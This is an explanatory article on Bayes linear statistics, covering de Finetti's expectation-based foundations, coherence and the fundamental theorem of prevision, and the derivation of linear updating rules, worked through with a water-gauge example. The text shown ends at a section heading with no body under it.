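# Bayes linear updating: revising beliefs from expectations, variances and covariances alone

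## The problem: learning from data without a full probability distribution

Bayes linear statistics is a method for revising beliefs about unknown quantities when data arrive. The user states a mean and a variance for each quantity and a covariance for each pair of quantities. A formula then combines these numbers with the data to give revised means and variances, without requiring the user to choose a probability distribution. Durham University's *Bayes linear methods home page* describes the methods as subjective analyses "based on expectation and covariance structures, rather than on distributional assumptions". "Subjective" here means that the numbers record one person's beliefs.

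The method's philosophical starting point is the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's view that expectation, rather than probability, is the basic measure of belief. *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference* (Astfalck, Bird and Williamson, 2024) dates the method to a 1981 paper by Michael Goldstein, a statistician at Durham. Work on partially stated beliefs is older. *Discussion*, a page in the documentation of the statistical software package mogp-emulator, names M. Stone in 1963 and J. A. Hartigan in 1969 as among the first to take it up.

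### Quantities, means and covariances

A random quantity is a number the person does not yet know, such as tomorrow's river level or the count of faulty parts in a crate. An event such as rain can also be treated as a random quantity, equal to 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

The expectation of a random quantity X, written E[X] and also called its mean, is the person's fair price for X. If a ticket pays X pounds, someone with E[X] = 10 is equally willing to buy or sell it for £10. If X is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its fair price is the probability of the event. The fair price of two tickets together is the sum of their separate fair prices, and doubling a ticket's payout doubles its fair price.

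The variance measures how far from the mean the person expects X to fall:

var[X] = E[(X − E[X])²]

Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as X. The covariance of two quantities measures how far the person expects them to move together:

cov[X,Y] = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])]

The covariance of X and Y is positive if the person expects Y to be high when X is high, and negative if they expect the opposite. Variance and covariance are themselves expectations, of a square and of a product, so they require no new kind of judgement. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on units. Two quantities with covariance zero are uncorrelated. Independence is a stronger condition, under which learning the value of one quantity changes no belief about the other.

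The variance matrix of n quantities is the square table with their variances down the diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. It must be non-negative definite, which means that every weighted sum of the quantities has a variance of zero or more. If three quantities each had a variance of 1 and every pair had a correlation of −0.9, for example, the variance of their sum would be 3 + 6 × (−0.9) = −2.4, which is impossible because a variance is an expected square. The second-order specification of a collection of quantities consists of only their means, variances and covariances.

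### What Bayes' theorem needs

The standard way to learn from data is conditioning: the person replaces the probability of a hypothesis H by its conditional probability given the observed event E. Bayes' theorem gives that number as

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses the example of J. Doe, a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. The country then had about 275 million people, and roughly 2.4 million of them were dead by the end of the year, so the probability that Doe died in 2000 is 0.0087. Suppose we then learn that Doe was at least 75 years old. People of that age made up 6.0% of the population but 57% of the deaths, so the theorem gives a new probability of 0.0087 × 0.57 / 0.060, or about 0.08, which is more than nine times the original.

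With two yes-or-no questions the bookkeeping is light. The trouble comes with more of them, because conditioning on any possible set of answers requires a joint distribution, a probability for every combination of values. There are 2^n combinations of n yes-or-no quantities. Their probabilities sum to one, so the person must state 2^n − 1 of them. A second-order specification of the same quantities takes n means and n(n − 1)/2 covariances. (The variances come free in this case, since a yes-or-no quantity with mean p always has variance p(1 − p). Other quantities need n variances as well.)

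| Yes-or-no quantities | Probabilities in a joint distribution | Means and covariances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 210 |
| 50 | about 1.1 million billion | 1,275 |

Specifying fewer numbers can lose information, even with only three quantities. Suppose the first two are the scores of two fair coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The third could be the score of another fair coin, or it could be 1 if the first two coins differ and 0 if they match. Under both arrangements every mean is 1/2 and every covariance is zero, so the six numbers in the right-hand column are the same. But the first two tosses determine the third quantity only in the second arrangement; in the first, they don't help predict it. The seventh number distinguishes the two arrangements, and a person who states only means and covariances leaves it out.

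For quantities on a continuous scale, such as lengths or temperatures, no finite list of probabilities suffices. Statisticians deal with this by choosing a family of distributions with a few adjustable parameters, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution, and letting the family determine everything else. In *Introduction to Bayes Linear Statistics*, Cumming and Vernon (2010) note that choosing a distribution amounts to stating infinitely many expectations (of X, X², X³ and so on), and they doubt that anyone believes them all. They also question whether conjugate distributions, the pairs of prior and data model for which Bayes' theorem has a simple algebraic solution, reflect what the person believes or are merely convenient. Outside the conjugate cases, the answer takes heavy computation, and in high dimensions it can be sensitive to details of the specification that nobody thought about.

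The University of Strathclyde's *Bayes linear methods*, a page on risk and reliability work, notes that it is hard to write down a distribution over many unknowns that truly represents an expert's judgement. In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* (2006), Goldstein calls the basic ideas of the Bayesian approach very simple and defends subjective analysis as the only feasible approach to many large practical problems, but he objects to how much a full analysis requires. In *Rejoinder* (2006), Berger, an advocate of "objective" Bayesian methods, reports Goldstein's view that the full subjective analysis is "forbidding in its complexity".

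None of this proves that specifying less is better. A Bayesian can fairly reply that a roughly right distribution, checked for sensitivity, uses knowledge that means and covariances leave out, as the coin example shows. The case for the Bayes linear approach is strongest when the person has considered views about averages, spreads and associations but would have to invent anything more detailed.

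### The gauge

One small example will serve throughout. A tank holds water to an unknown level X, in centimetres. From experience, the person gives X mean 10 and variance 4, so a standard deviation of 2. A gauge on the tank produces a reading D, which equals the true level plus an error:

D = X + e

The person gives the error mean 0 and variance 1, and judges it uncorrelated with X. The gauge then reads 13.

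These statements fix everything in the second-order specification of X and D. The mean of the reading is

E[D] = E[X] + E[e] = 10 + 0 = 10

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, which here is zero, so

var[D] = 4 + 1 = 5

And since D contains X itself plus something uncorrelated with it,

cov[X,D] = var[X] + cov[X,e] = 4 + 0 = 4

The correlation between level and reading is 4/√(4 × 5), or about 0.89. It is a decent gauge.

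The statements do not determine a probability distribution. One person who agrees with all of them might believe that X and e are independent and normally distributed. If she conditions on the reading of 13, Bayes' theorem gives her a level with mean 12.4 and variance 0.8. A second person might know that an automatic valve leaves the tank's level at either 8 or 12, with equal probability, and that the gauge always reads exactly 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability and independently of the level. His beliefs also match the statements, since 8 and 12 average 10 and each lies 2 away from it, which makes the variance 4. But for him a reading of 13 is possible only if the level is 12 and the gauge reads 1 too high, so Bayes' theorem gives him a level of 12 with no uncertainty.

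The Bayes linear approach can update beliefs about the tank using only expectations, variances and covariances, whereas Bayes' theorem requires a full probability distribution.

### The updating equations

The two equations on which everything else in the subject depends are

E_D[X] = E[X] + cov[X,D] var[D]⁻¹ (D − E[D])

var_D[X] = var[X] − cov[X,D] var[D]⁻¹ cov[D,X]

On the left of the first is the adjusted expectation of X given D. On the right, D − E[D] is the surprise in the data, the amount by which the reading departs from what the person expected. The factor in front of it, cov[X,D] var[D]⁻¹, converts that surprise into a change of belief about X. For single numbers var[D]⁻¹ simply means 1/var[D]. If X and D are lists of quantities it is the inverse of a variance matrix, and cov[X,D] is the table of covariances between members of X and members of D, with cov[D,X] the same table turned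 on its side. (Some variance matrices have no inverse, and a substitute called a pseudo-inverse then takes its place.)

With the gauge's numbers, the adjusted expectation is 10 + (4/5)(D − 10). Until the gauge is read this is itself a random quantity, a recipe for turning any reading into an estimate. Putting in the reading of 13 gives the observed adjusted expectation, written with a small d:

E_d[X] = 10 + (4/5) × 3 = 12.4

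The person's mean moves four fifths of the way from 10 to 13, because four fifths of the reading's variance comes from the level and the rest from the error. With a poor gauge whose error had variance 16, the fraction would drop to 4/20, and the same reading would move the mean only to 10.6.

The second equation gives the adjusted variance, 4 − 4 × 4/5 = 0.8, which is the squared error the person expects the adjusted expectation to have. It does not depend on the actual reading, so they can calculate it before looking at the gauge, or before deciding whether to buy one.

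Nothing changes in principle with more quantities. Cumming and Vernon take four, each with mean 0 and variance 100, and observe two of them. The specification consists of four means, four variances and six covariances. One of the unobserved quantities has correlations of 0.52 and 0.61 with the two data. The other has correlations of 0.32 and 0.98. The data turn out to be −8 and 10. Cumming and Vernon find adjusted expectations of 2.02 for the first unobserved quantity and 9.20 for the second, which follows its close companion most of the way to 10. The adjusted variances are 49.06 and 4.64, so the same two observations remove about half of the prior variance in one case and 95% in the other. (A recomputation from these two-decimal correlations differs slightly in the last digits.)

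Practitioners value this approach because it requires them to specify less. *A Bayes Linear Emulation*, the tutorial for hmer, a software package for building fast statistical approximations of slow computer models, describes the approach as a pragmatic version of a full Bayesian analysis that makes beliefs simpler to state. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026) likewise cites its "low burden of specification", and makes the bolder claim that a person can state expectations without any underlying distribution, even an implicit one.

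The claim that a person may start from expectation needs defending, since most textbooks start from the distribution. They define the expectation of a continuous quantity as an integral over its distribution, which would mean that nobody can assign a mean of 10 to the water level without first assigning a probability to every range of levels.

A second question is why we should use these two equations, since many other rules would also move a mean of 10 towards a reading of 13. For the tank, the equations give the same result as conditioning does for the person with normal distributions, although the calculation did not assume normality. They would also give an estimate of 12.4 for the man with the valve, who knows that the level is 12.

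His case raises the hardest question, which is in what sense 12.4 is what a person ought to believe once the gauge reads 13. Cumming and Vernon list several readings of the adjusted expectation. It may be a tractable approximation to the answer a full Bayesian analysis would give, but then some full distribution must exist to give that answer. It may be an estimator, a sensible way of combining data with a few prior judgements, but that alone doesn't make it a belief. Or it may be a basic expression of belief in its own right. Goldstein favours treating conditioning as the derivative notion. His *Bayes Linear Methods I* (1998) describes the ordinary Bayesian analysis as a special case of the Bayes linear one.

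## De Finetti's case for expectation as the starting point, 1931 to 1975

De Finetti argued for more than forty years that a person can state beliefs without first choosing a distribution. In a 1931 essay, he proposed measuring a belief by the price at which someone would trade on it. In his two-volume treatise *Theory of Probability*, which appeared in English in 1974 and 1975, he applied this method to every random quantity and made expectation, which he called "prevision", the basic notion.

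### Prices and penalties

De Finetti (1931), in *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad* (the Spanish version of the Italian essay), imagines someone who keeps a betting bank on a contest. For each event, such as a particular competitor winning, the banker sets the price p of a ticket that pays one lira if the event happens. He must then sell or buy as many tickets at that price as the public wants. De Finetti defines p as the probability of the event for that banker. The banker gains nothing by setting p above or below what he thinks the ticket is worth, because people can sell to him if the price is too high and buy from him if it is too low.

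The later version covers any random quantity X. The person names a number x and must accept a bet that pays c(X − x) for whatever c an opponent chooses. Wheeler explains in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* that the sign of c determines whether the person buys or sells, and its size determines how many units. Suppose the person with the tank names 10 for the water level and the level turns out to be 13. With c = 2 they win £6, and with c = −2 they lose £6.

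De Finetti's second definition needs no opponent. The person names x, waits until X is known, and pays a penalty of K(X − x)², where K sets the unit, say one penny per square centimetre. Their prevision is the x they choose. Wilkinson (1995), in *Bayes linear covariance matrix adjustment*, a doctoral thesis that Goldstein supervised, starts from this definition. Expanding the square, with K = 1, gives the number that the penalty draws out:

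E[(X − x)²] = E[X²] − 2xE[X] + x² = var[X] + (E[X] − x)²

Only the last term depends on x, and it is zero when x is the mean. For the tank, naming 10 brings an expected penalty of 4, and naming 12 doubles it to 8. A different penalty would elicit a different summary. Suppose someone thinks X has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 100. If the penalty were the distance between X and x, they would do best to name 0, the median. Under the squared penalty, they would do best to name 10, the mean.

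This algebra assumes the person already has expectations for squares, so it can't give the penalty definition its meaning. But it shows that someone with fair prices would name the same number under either scheme. Wheeler notes that the two definitions, each with its own test of coherence, give the same previsions.

### How incoherent prices lose money

A set of prices is coherent if no combination of bets at those prices loses for certain. Two conditions follow from this.

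The first is that a prevision must lie within the possible range of the quantity. Suppose the tank is 20 centimetres deep and someone prices a ticket on its level at £25. An opponent sells them the ticket at that price, but it pays out at most £20, so they lose at least £5. If they priced it at −£1, they would pay someone £1 to take a ticket whose payout is never below £0, so they would lose at least £1.

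The second condition is that previsions add. Suppose a person prices X at £10, Y at £8 and X + Y at £20. An opponent sells them the ticket on the sum for £20 and buys the two separate tickets from them for £10 and £8. The person will receive X + Y on one ticket and owe X and Y on the others, so the payouts cancel and they lose £2 whatever the values of X and Y. If they had priced the sum at £15, the opponent would trade in the other direction and they would lose £3. Given their prices for X and Y, they can avoid a sure loss only by pricing the sum at £18.

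The penalty scheme leads to the same conclusion. If the person names 10, 8 and 20, they could have named 10⅔, 8⅔ and 19⅓ instead, where the third number is the sum of the first two. Their total penalty would have been lower by exactly 4/3, whatever the values of X and Y. If X is 10 and Y is 8, the total penalty is 4 for the original numbers and 2⅔ for the new ones. Someone whose numbers already satisfy the conditions has no alternative that lowers the penalty for every possible X and Y.

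If a person has priced every weighted sum of their quantities, the two conditions are also sufficient. Because prices add, any package of fair bets has price zero. The range condition then places zero within the range of the package's possible payoffs, so the package cannot be certain to lose a fixed amount, however small. De Finetti gave the same argument in 1931, when he pointed out that fair bets have an expected gain of zero and that an average of positive numbers cannot be zero.

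"Fair price" itself has two readings, which *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (2012) separates. On the reading that de Finetti seems to have intended, the person is indifferent between X and a fixed sum. On the other, they will buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one, but promise nothing at the exact price. The arithmetic above survives either way, since an opponent who can take £2 for certain can afford to sweeten each deal by a penny. (Theories of lower previsions go further and allow a gap between the buying and selling prices.)

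### Probability as a special case

Since a probability is the fair price of a quantity worth 1 or 0, the usual rules of probability follow from the two conditions on prices. A probability lies between 0 and 1 because the quantity does. If two events cannot both happen, the quantity for "one or the other" is the sum of the quantities for each event, so the probabilities add.

De Finetti's own example is a contest with two Italian entrants. The banker sells tickets that pay 100 lire, priced at 60 for a victory by the first Italian, 20 for a victory by the second, and only 75 for a victory by either. A gambler can buy the 75-lire ticket and sell the other two for a total of 80, keeping 5 lire whoever wins because the payouts cancel. Coherence therefore requires the third price to be 80, given the first two. But it places no further constraint on those two, and de Finetti regarded all opinions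 that satisfy the rule as equally legitimate in themselves. He opened his treatise with the sentence "Probability does not exist", which *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) interprets as a statement of method.

Defining probability in terms of expectation was not new. Wilkinson points out that Thomas Bayes began his 1763 essay by defining probability, in effect, as the expected value of such a 0-or-1 quantity. Textbooks later reversed the order and defined expectation in terms of probability.

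### Stating some beliefs and leaving others unstated

Whether probability or expectation comes first matters when a person can't, or won't, state everything. Suppose the tank's level could only be a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 20. Starting with probability, the person would have to supply 20 probabilities (the 21st follows from the rest) before they had a mean. If they start with expectation, they can just give the mean as 10. They can add a probability for an overflow if they have a view about that, and leave the rest unstated. According to Goldstein, de Finetti chose expectation as his basic notion because it allows this freedom.

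De Finetti also did not require a prior list of the possible worlds on which the random quantities depend. The collection of priced quantities need not contain all the sums and multiples of its members, either. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013) lists this as one way in which coherent previsions are more general than ordinary expectations.

The choice of starting point is more than a matter of taste when beliefs are only partly specified. Wheeler notes that additive probabilities and previsions correspond one-to-one, so a full set of either determines the other. He also notes that, with a suitable translation, de Finetti's quantities are mathematically equivalent to functions on a fixed set of possibilities. But the correspondence is between complete specifications, so it gives no reason to think that someone who has stated a mean of 10 must also specify a full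 distribution.

### Variances are previsions too, and logic limits them

A variance requires one more price. The person who gives the tank mean 10 and variance 4 is pricing a ticket that pays X² at 104, because var[X] = E[X²] − E[X]². Similarly, a covariance requires a price for a ticket that pays XY, because cov[X,Y] = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. These prices are ordinary previsions, so the possible values of the quantities constrain them.

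Take a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a batch that passes inspection. A number in that range is never smaller than its own square, so E[X²] cannot exceed E[X]. If the mean is m, then

var[X] = E[X²] − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

If X lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.9, its variance cannot exceed 0.09. Someone who states a variance of 0.12 is committed to a price of 0.81 + 0.12 = 0.93 for X². An opponent can then sell them X² for 0.93 and buy X from them for 0.90. They have paid a net 0.03 for X² − X, which is never positive, so they lose at least 0.03.

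If a quantity lies between a and b and has mean m, its variance is at most (m − a)(b − m), and it reaches that limit only if its value is always a or b. For example, if the tank's level always stays between 8 and 12 and has a mean of 10, its variance is at most 2 × 2 = 4. Someone who states these bounds, a mean of 10 and a variance of 4 has therefore implied that the level is either 8 or 12, with equal probability. The variance can also have a lower limit above zero. A count of faulty parts with a mean of 2.5 has a variance of at least 0.25, because every whole number differs from 2.5 by at least 0.5.

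Covariances can have tighter limits than those implied by correlations lying between −1 and 1. If two events have probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the probability that both happen lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The covariance therefore lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the correlation between about −0.33 and 0.33. A stated correlation of 0.5 would still give a non-negative definite variance matrix, but someone who bet according to it would lose money for certain. Wilkinson's thesis requires only that a variance matrix be non-negative definite, which is enough for quantities that can take any value but not for bounded ones.

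### The fundamental theorem of prevision

The limit on the variance is an instance of the fundamental theorem of prevision. If a person has stated coherent previsions for several quantities, the theorem gives a lowest and a highest value for the prevision E[Y] of another quantity Y. Any value in this range keeps the whole collection coherent, and any value outside it exposes the person to a sure loss. The two bounds sometimes coincide, as in the earlier example where prices of 10 and 8 required a price of 18 for the sum. For a quantity X between 0 and 1 with mean 0.9, the theorem puts E[X²] between 0.81 and 0.90, so the variance is between 0 and 0.09.

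Someone who gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.6 and rain on Sunday 0.7 must give rain on both days a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. It can't exceed 0.6 because rain on both days includes rain on Saturday. If they priced a ticket paying 1 for rain on both days at 0.2, below the lower limit, an opponent could buy it and sell them the matching Saturday and Sunday tickets for a total of 1.3. The person would be 1.1 out of pocket and hold a combined position worth at most 1.

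With more quantities the bounds are harder to see by eye, but a computer can find them. Each of the four possible weekends here gets an unknown weight of zero or more. The weights must sum to 1 and reproduce the two stated probabilities, and the bounds are the smallest and largest weights that the wet-wet weekend can then have. Finding them is a linear programming problem, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Lad, Dickey and Rahman (1990), in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, recast de Finetti's theorem in this form and extended it from events to general quantities. Their version also accepts vaguer inputs, such as a bound on a prevision or a judgement that one prevision exceeds another.

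The weights in that calculation are probabilities, which gives the sceptic a better argument. For events, de Finetti's theorem implies that prices are coherent if and only if some full (finitely additive) probability agrees with them. *Constructive Probability* treats this as the same theorem as the fundamental theorem of asset pricing in finance, where the absence of riskless profit corresponds to coherence. The sceptic could therefore say that every coherent person has a distribution behind their prices. But in general many distributions agree with the same prices. The woman with normal distributions and the man with the valve both agree with everything stated about the tank. A third person, who has stated only the means, variances and covariance, need not adopt either of their distributions.

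### Whittle and Lad

The textbook *Probability via Expectation*, first published in 1970 as *Probability*, takes a few properties of expectation as axioms. Its author, the Cambridge mathematician Peter Whittle, assumes that the expectation of a non-negative quantity is non-negative, that expectation is linear, and that the constant 1 has expectation 1. He also assumes that if a sequence of quantities rises towards X, their expectations rise towards E[X]. He then defines probabilities as expectations of quantities that are either 0 or 1, and derives the standard theorems.

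Whittle's book shows that starting from expectation loses nothing in ordinary probability theory. It supports de Finetti's philosophy less strongly, because Whittle motivates the axioms by how averages behave, not by betting prices. His axiom about rising sequences also requires more than coherence does. De Finetti had noted in 1931 that, with infinitely many mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens may be greater than the sum of their probabilities. For example, a person could be certain that someone will pick a whole number but give each number probability zero, and no finite set of bets would guarantee them a loss.

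Frank Lad, a statistician in Christchurch, New Zealand, stayed closer to de Finetti. His book *Operational Subjective Statistical Methods* (1996) defines a quantity as the result of a measurement that someone could carry out, so there is always a fact to settle the bet. In their 1990 paper, Lad, Dickey and Rahman connect prevision with the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between asserting a proposition and merely contemplating it. They treat a precise prevision as a completion of Frege's notion of assertion, and stated bounds as something between assertion and mere contemplation. On this view, a partial specification fully states what the person is prepared to assert.

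### Does the price measure belief or attitude to money?

Most people dislike risk, so the prices they would pay for bets reflect that dislike as well as their beliefs. For example, a person might have £1,000 and value each doubling of their wealth equally, so that their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth. They would pay at most £382 for an even chance of winning £1,000, although its mean is £500. If prices behave like this, the price of several bets together need not equal the sum of their separate prices, and the argument from sure loss does not apply.

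The usual reply is to keep the stakes small. For an even chance of winning £1, the same person would pay only about an eightieth of a penny less than 50p. But small stakes also give people less reason to be careful. With a penalty of a penny per square centimetre, someone who names 11 for the tank instead of 10 expects to lose just one extra penny.

De Finetti replied in 1931 that judging a bet to be fair is different from judging it worth taking. He conceded that love or fear of risk could distort a single bet, but argued that a banker who must accept any bet on either side has to obey the rules of probability or lose. Angelini and Maturo also defend prices in money. They contrast risk aversion with "rigidity in the face of risk" and argue that additivity holds exactly when prices are on the monetary scale. This saves the definition, but only by assuming away the risk aversion that caused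 the problem.

The penalty definition avoids part of the problem, because there is no opponent who might know something the person doesn't. But the penalty is still money, so someone who particularly fears large losses will shift their answer. For the quantity with a 10% chance of being 100, they would name a number above 10 to reduce the largest possible penalty. Wilkinson objects that the loss should be measured in utility, meaning what outcomes are worth to the person. However, utility is usually defined using probability, which prevision was meant to replace, and he finds de Finetti's treatment of this circularity unsatisfactory.

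Wilkinson prefers to pay people in raffle tickets for a single prize. Losing twice as many tickets means losing twice as much chance of the prize, so a person's attitude to money doesn't affect their answers. In 1961 Cedric Smith proposed a version in which the prize is a small diamond hidden in a block of beeswax, and people use pieces of the wax as currency. Leonard Savage pointed out that this currency would work poorly for asking someone about the future of the diamond market. The scheme depends on treating each ticket, or each gram of wax, as equally likely to win, and Wilkinson suspects that any careful definition of prevision must rely on a similar assumption.

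If he is right, expectation is not entirely independent of probability, but the dependence seems limited. The person has to accept that raffle tickets have equal chances, which is a judgement about the measuring device, but doesn't have to assign a probability to every level of water in the tank.

### Where the covariances come from

A more practical worry is that people may be unable to state covariances. Hardly anyone has a feel for what to pay for a ticket that returns the product of two quantities. There are also many covariances to state, because 50 quantities form 1,225 pairs.

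In their textbook *Bayes Linear Statistics* (2007), Goldstein and David Wooff have the person first identify the quantities of interest and the sources of their variation, then quantify those sources. In the gauge example, the person did not have to assess the covariance of 4 between level and reading directly, because it followed from the judgement that the reading is the level plus an unrelated error. If a second gauge of the same kind has its own unrelated error, the two readings also have covariance 4, since they share only the level. If the person thinks that both gauges came from a batch with a common calibration error of variance 0.5, unrelated to everything else, the covariance between the readings becomes 4.5. A covariance matrix built this way is always non-negative definite, whereas one filled in pair by pair may not be.

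Other routes ask about something more familiar than a product. One is to think about a difference. Suppose tomorrow's level also has variance 4 and the person expects the overnight change to have a standard deviation of about 1. Since

var[X − Y] = var[X] + var[Y] − 2cov[X,Y]

the covariance is (4 + 4 − 1)/2 = 3.5. Another is to ask how far the person would move their estimate of the level if the gauge read one centimetre higher. An answer of 0.8, multiplied by the reading's variance of 5, returns the covariance of 4. This assumes that they would revise by the adjusted expectation, so it is better as a check than as a foundation.

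Variances can also be hard to specify. People find it easier to give a range that they are fairly sure contains the quantity, but turning a range into a variance requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the method was meant to avoid such assumptions. It is better to try several variances and see whether the conclusions change.

### Conditioning brings the detail back

So far all the beliefs have been beliefs at one time. When data arrived, de Finetti still revised beliefs by conditioning on an event. He defined the conditional prevision of X given an event H as the fair price for X in a deal that is called off if H does not happen. Write H for the quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A deal at price y then pays H(X − y), and for the deal to be fair this must have prevision zero. So E[HX] − yE[H] = 0, and

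E[X | H] = E[HX] / E[H]

whenever E[H] is not zero. This is a statement about expectations, and it looks economical. But H here is a particular observation, such as "the gauge reads 13". To be ready for any reading, the person needs E[H] and E[HX] for every reading that could occur. If the gauge shows whole centimetres from 0 to 20, there are 21 possible readings, and with three such gauges there are 9,261 combinations. The two means, two variances and one covariance that the person stated for the tank and its gauge do not determine these numbers.

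Goldstein says that the "liberating aspect" of de Finetti's approach is "somewhat lost" at this point, because conditioning on events again requires a finely detailed specification. He acknowledges that Lad's work allows one to compute bounds on the conditional previsions that agree with a partial specification. But a person who wants a single revised estimate from means, variances and covariances needs a different rule for learning from data.

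## Linear Bayes rules in the 1960s: where the updating equations come from

Statisticians arrived at such a rule in the 1960s by restricting the form of the estimate. They looked for the best estimate that is a constant plus a weighted sum of the data, and finding it takes only means, variances and covariances. M. Stone took up the idea in 1963, in a paper on the robustness of "non-ideal" decision procedures. In 1969 Hartigan proposed a method of linear prediction that combines prior information with new data, as Bayesians do, but uses only the first two moments of the unknowns and observations in place of a complete probability model. (The first moment of a quantity is its mean, and second moments are expectations of squares and products.)

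### The best straight line for one reading

Suppose someone has to commit to a formula before reading the gauge. They will estimate the level as a + bD, and they want to choose a and b to minimise the expected squared error

E[(X − a − bD)²]

This is the penalty de Finetti used to define prevision, except that the number the person names may now depend on the reading.

The expected square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. For the error X − a − bD, this gives

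E[(X − a − bD)²] = var[X − bD] + (E[X] − a − bE[D])²

The constant a does not affect the variance, because adding a constant does not change how far a quantity is from its mean. It appears only in the last term, which is zero when a = E[X] − bE[D]. The estimate is then E[X] + b(D − E[D]).

That leaves b. Expanding the variance and completing the square gives

var[X − bD] = var[X] − 2b cov[X,D] + b² var[D]

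= var[D] (b − cov[X,D]/var[D])² + var[X] − cov[X,D]²/var[D]

The squared term is zero when b = cov[X,D]/var[D] and positive for any other b. This value of b is the multiplier in the adjusted expectation for a single reading. The remainder, var[X] − cov[X,D]²/var[D], is the adjusted variance.

For the gauge, var[X] and cov[X,D] are both 4 and var[D] is 5, so the expected squared error is

4 − 8b + 5b² = 5(b − 0.8)² + 0.8

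The best b is therefore 0.8, and a is 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 2. When the gauge reads 13, the estimate 2 + 0.8D is 12.4. The expected squared error of this rule is 0.8, compared with 4 for always estimating 10 and 1 for taking every reading at face value.

The derivation uses only the fact that expectations add, so it needs no distribution. A nonlinear rule such as a + bD + cD² might have a smaller expected error, but calculating that error would require further expectations that the person has not stated, such as E[XD²] and E[D⁴].

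### Several readings

With k readings the estimate becomes a + b₁D₁ + … + bₖDₖ. This is a + bᵀD for short, where b and D are columns of k entries and the raised T turns a column into a row. The best constant is again the one that makes the mean error zero. The expected squared error is then

var[X] − 2cov[X,D]b + bᵀvar[D]b

Setting its derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives k linear equations:

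var[D] b = cov[D,X]

If var[D] has an inverse, the solution is b* = var[D]⁻¹cov[D,X]. To confirm that this is a minimum, rewrite the expected squared error as

(b − b*)ᵀvar[D](b − b*) + var[X] − cov[X,D]var[D]⁻¹cov[D,X]

The first term is the variance of a weighted sum of the readings, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero at b = b*. The rest is the adjusted variance. If X is a list of unknowns, the person can find the best weights for each one separately. Stacking these rows of weights gives the matrix cov[X,D]var[D]⁻¹ in the general formula.

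The k equations require the error to be uncorrelated with every reading. This property later allowed Goldstein to describe updating as a projection. If the error had a positive covariance with one of the readings, the person could reduce the error by giving that reading a little more weight.

Suppose a second gauge of the same kind, whose error is uncorrelated with the first gauge's, reads 12. Each reading has variance 5 and has covariance 4 with the other reading and with the level. The equations for the weights are 5b₁ + 4b₂ = 4 and 4b₁ + 5b₂ = 4, so each weight is 4/9. The estimate is 10 + (4/9)(3 + 2), or about 12.2, and the adjusted variance falls from 0.8 to 4 − 2 × (4/9) × 4, or about 0.44.

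### Actuaries, engineers and geologists

American actuaries were using a case of this formula in the 1920s. An insurer knows the average yearly claims m across all its customers, and also has n years of claims from one customer, with average x̄. The actuaries set that customer's premium at

(1 − Z)m + Zx̄, where Z = n/(n + N)

and Z is the "credibility" of the customer's own record. According to Jewell, in *Credible Means Are Exact Bayesian for Exponential Families* (1974), they relied on heuristic arguments and determined N by experiment. In 1967 the actuary Hans Bühlmann showed that the formula gives the least-squares linear estimate for any family of distributions, provided that N is the right ratio. The numerator is the average variance of a single customer's claims from year to year, and the denominator is the variance between customers in their true average claims.

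Suppose claims average £500, with a standard deviation of £300 from year to year and £100 between customers. Then N is 90,000/10,000 = 9. A customer whose claims have averaged £800 over three years has a credibility of 3/12, so their premium is £575. For the gauge, N is 1/4, and one reading has a credibility of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, as before.

The formula also appears in the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object by updating an estimate at each new measurement, and in kriging, which geologists use to estimate the ore in unsampled ground from nearby samples. Robinson (1991), in *That BLUP is a Good Thing*, notes that one can derive both, as well as credibility theory, from a method that animal breeders use to estimate genetic merit.

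### When the rule gives the posterior mean

Someone with a full distribution can compare the adjusted expectation with the posterior mean E[X | D], the mean that Bayes' theorem gives after the data. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any function of the data. If it is linear in D, it is also the best linear estimate, so it equals the adjusted expectation for every data set.

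The posterior mean is linear when X and D are jointly normal, so in that case 12.4 is also the Bayesian answer for the woman. By the 1960s it was well known that, for normal data with a normal prior, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean. Ericson showed in 1969 that the same holds for a variety of other distributions. According to Diaconis and Ylvisaker's *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families* (1979), Ericson and Hartigan independently worked out that means and variances determine the coefficients of the posterior mean whenever it is linear. Hartigan then used those coefficients to build his linear predictor.

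Diaconis and Ylvisaker also proved that, under mild conditions, the agreement extends to exponential families with their usual conjugate priors. Exponential families are a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, the binomial (for the number of successes in a fixed number of trials) and the Poisson (for counts). With such a prior, the posterior expectation of the data's underlying mean is linear in the data. Jewell had proved the one-dimensional case for insurance, after two other actuaries, Bailey and Mayerson, found particular examples.

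This covers many textbook models, but only with the right prior. Diaconis and Ylvisaker proved conversely that if the observations can fall anywhere in some interval, a posterior mean of this linear form implies a conjugate prior. For binomial data with n trials, the prior need not be conjugate; it only has to share its first n + 1 moments with a beta distribution. Goel and a co-author showed that in the general linear model, where the data are weighted sums of the unknowns plus errors, a linear posterior mean implies under various conditions that both the unknowns and the errors are normal.

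### Eight successes in ten trials

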